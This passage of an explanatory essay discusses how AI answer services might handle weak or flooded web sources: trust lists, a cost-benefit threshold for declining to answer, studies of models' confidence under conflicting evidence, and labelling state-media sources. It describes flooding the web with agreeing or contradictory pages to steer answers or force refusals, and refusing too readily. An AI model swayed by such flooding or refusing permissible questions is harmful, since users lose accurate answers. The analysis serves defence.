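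Whoever draws up the list gains editorial power. Even a simple rule against state-controlled media involves disputed judgments. Li and colleagues took their classifications from State Media Monitor, a database that reclassified the American government's foreign broadcasters from independent to controlled in 2025. A service that followed the database would have stopped citing Voice of America, including its articles from years earlier. If a few companies answer most people's questions, a publisher they leave out could lose much of its audience without learning why. Governments would also have a strong reason to press for changes to the list.

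Some of these drawbacks would be smaller if trust depended on the subject. A company's own website is a good source for its opening hours but a poor one for judging whether its product is the best. Publishing the list, with reasons and a way to appeal, would let outsiders challenge mistakes, although it would also show flooders which domains to buy.

### Declining to answer or warning the user

When the sources are too weak, a service can decline to answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one does harm *h*, and no answer does neither. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right exceeds

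*h*/(*b* + *h*)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the service should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. A question about a medicine's dose calls for a much higher threshold than one about hot dogs.

Models don't reliably decline to answer on their own when sources conflict. One test in *Whose Facts Win?* let models choose "Can't be answered" when two tables conflicted and nothing in them could settle the matter. Eight of the 13 models gave that option an average probability below 10%, and the highest average was 59%. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models had low confidence when the evidence conflicted with the correct answer. A service might respond to low confidence by searching further or warning the user, but a flood of pages that all agree may not lower the model's confidence.

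If an answer service refuses too readily, someone who wants to bury a true story could publish enough contradictory pages to make it decline to answer. Refusals would also be most common for questions about small places and questions in minority languages, where users may have few other sources.

An answer service can warn users about a source instead of blocking it, which keeps the information available. Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbots either block Russian state-attributed sources or label them with their origin and owner. He told Wired that the problem is "not only an issue of removal", because users need context when such a source appears among trusted ones, according to ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda*. A service can label a source with its owner only if someone has identified the owner, but it can warn that a claim has little evidence without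 that information. For example, a service could have told users that the only source for Thomas Germain's hot-dog-eating title was his own website, without working out whether the contest took place.
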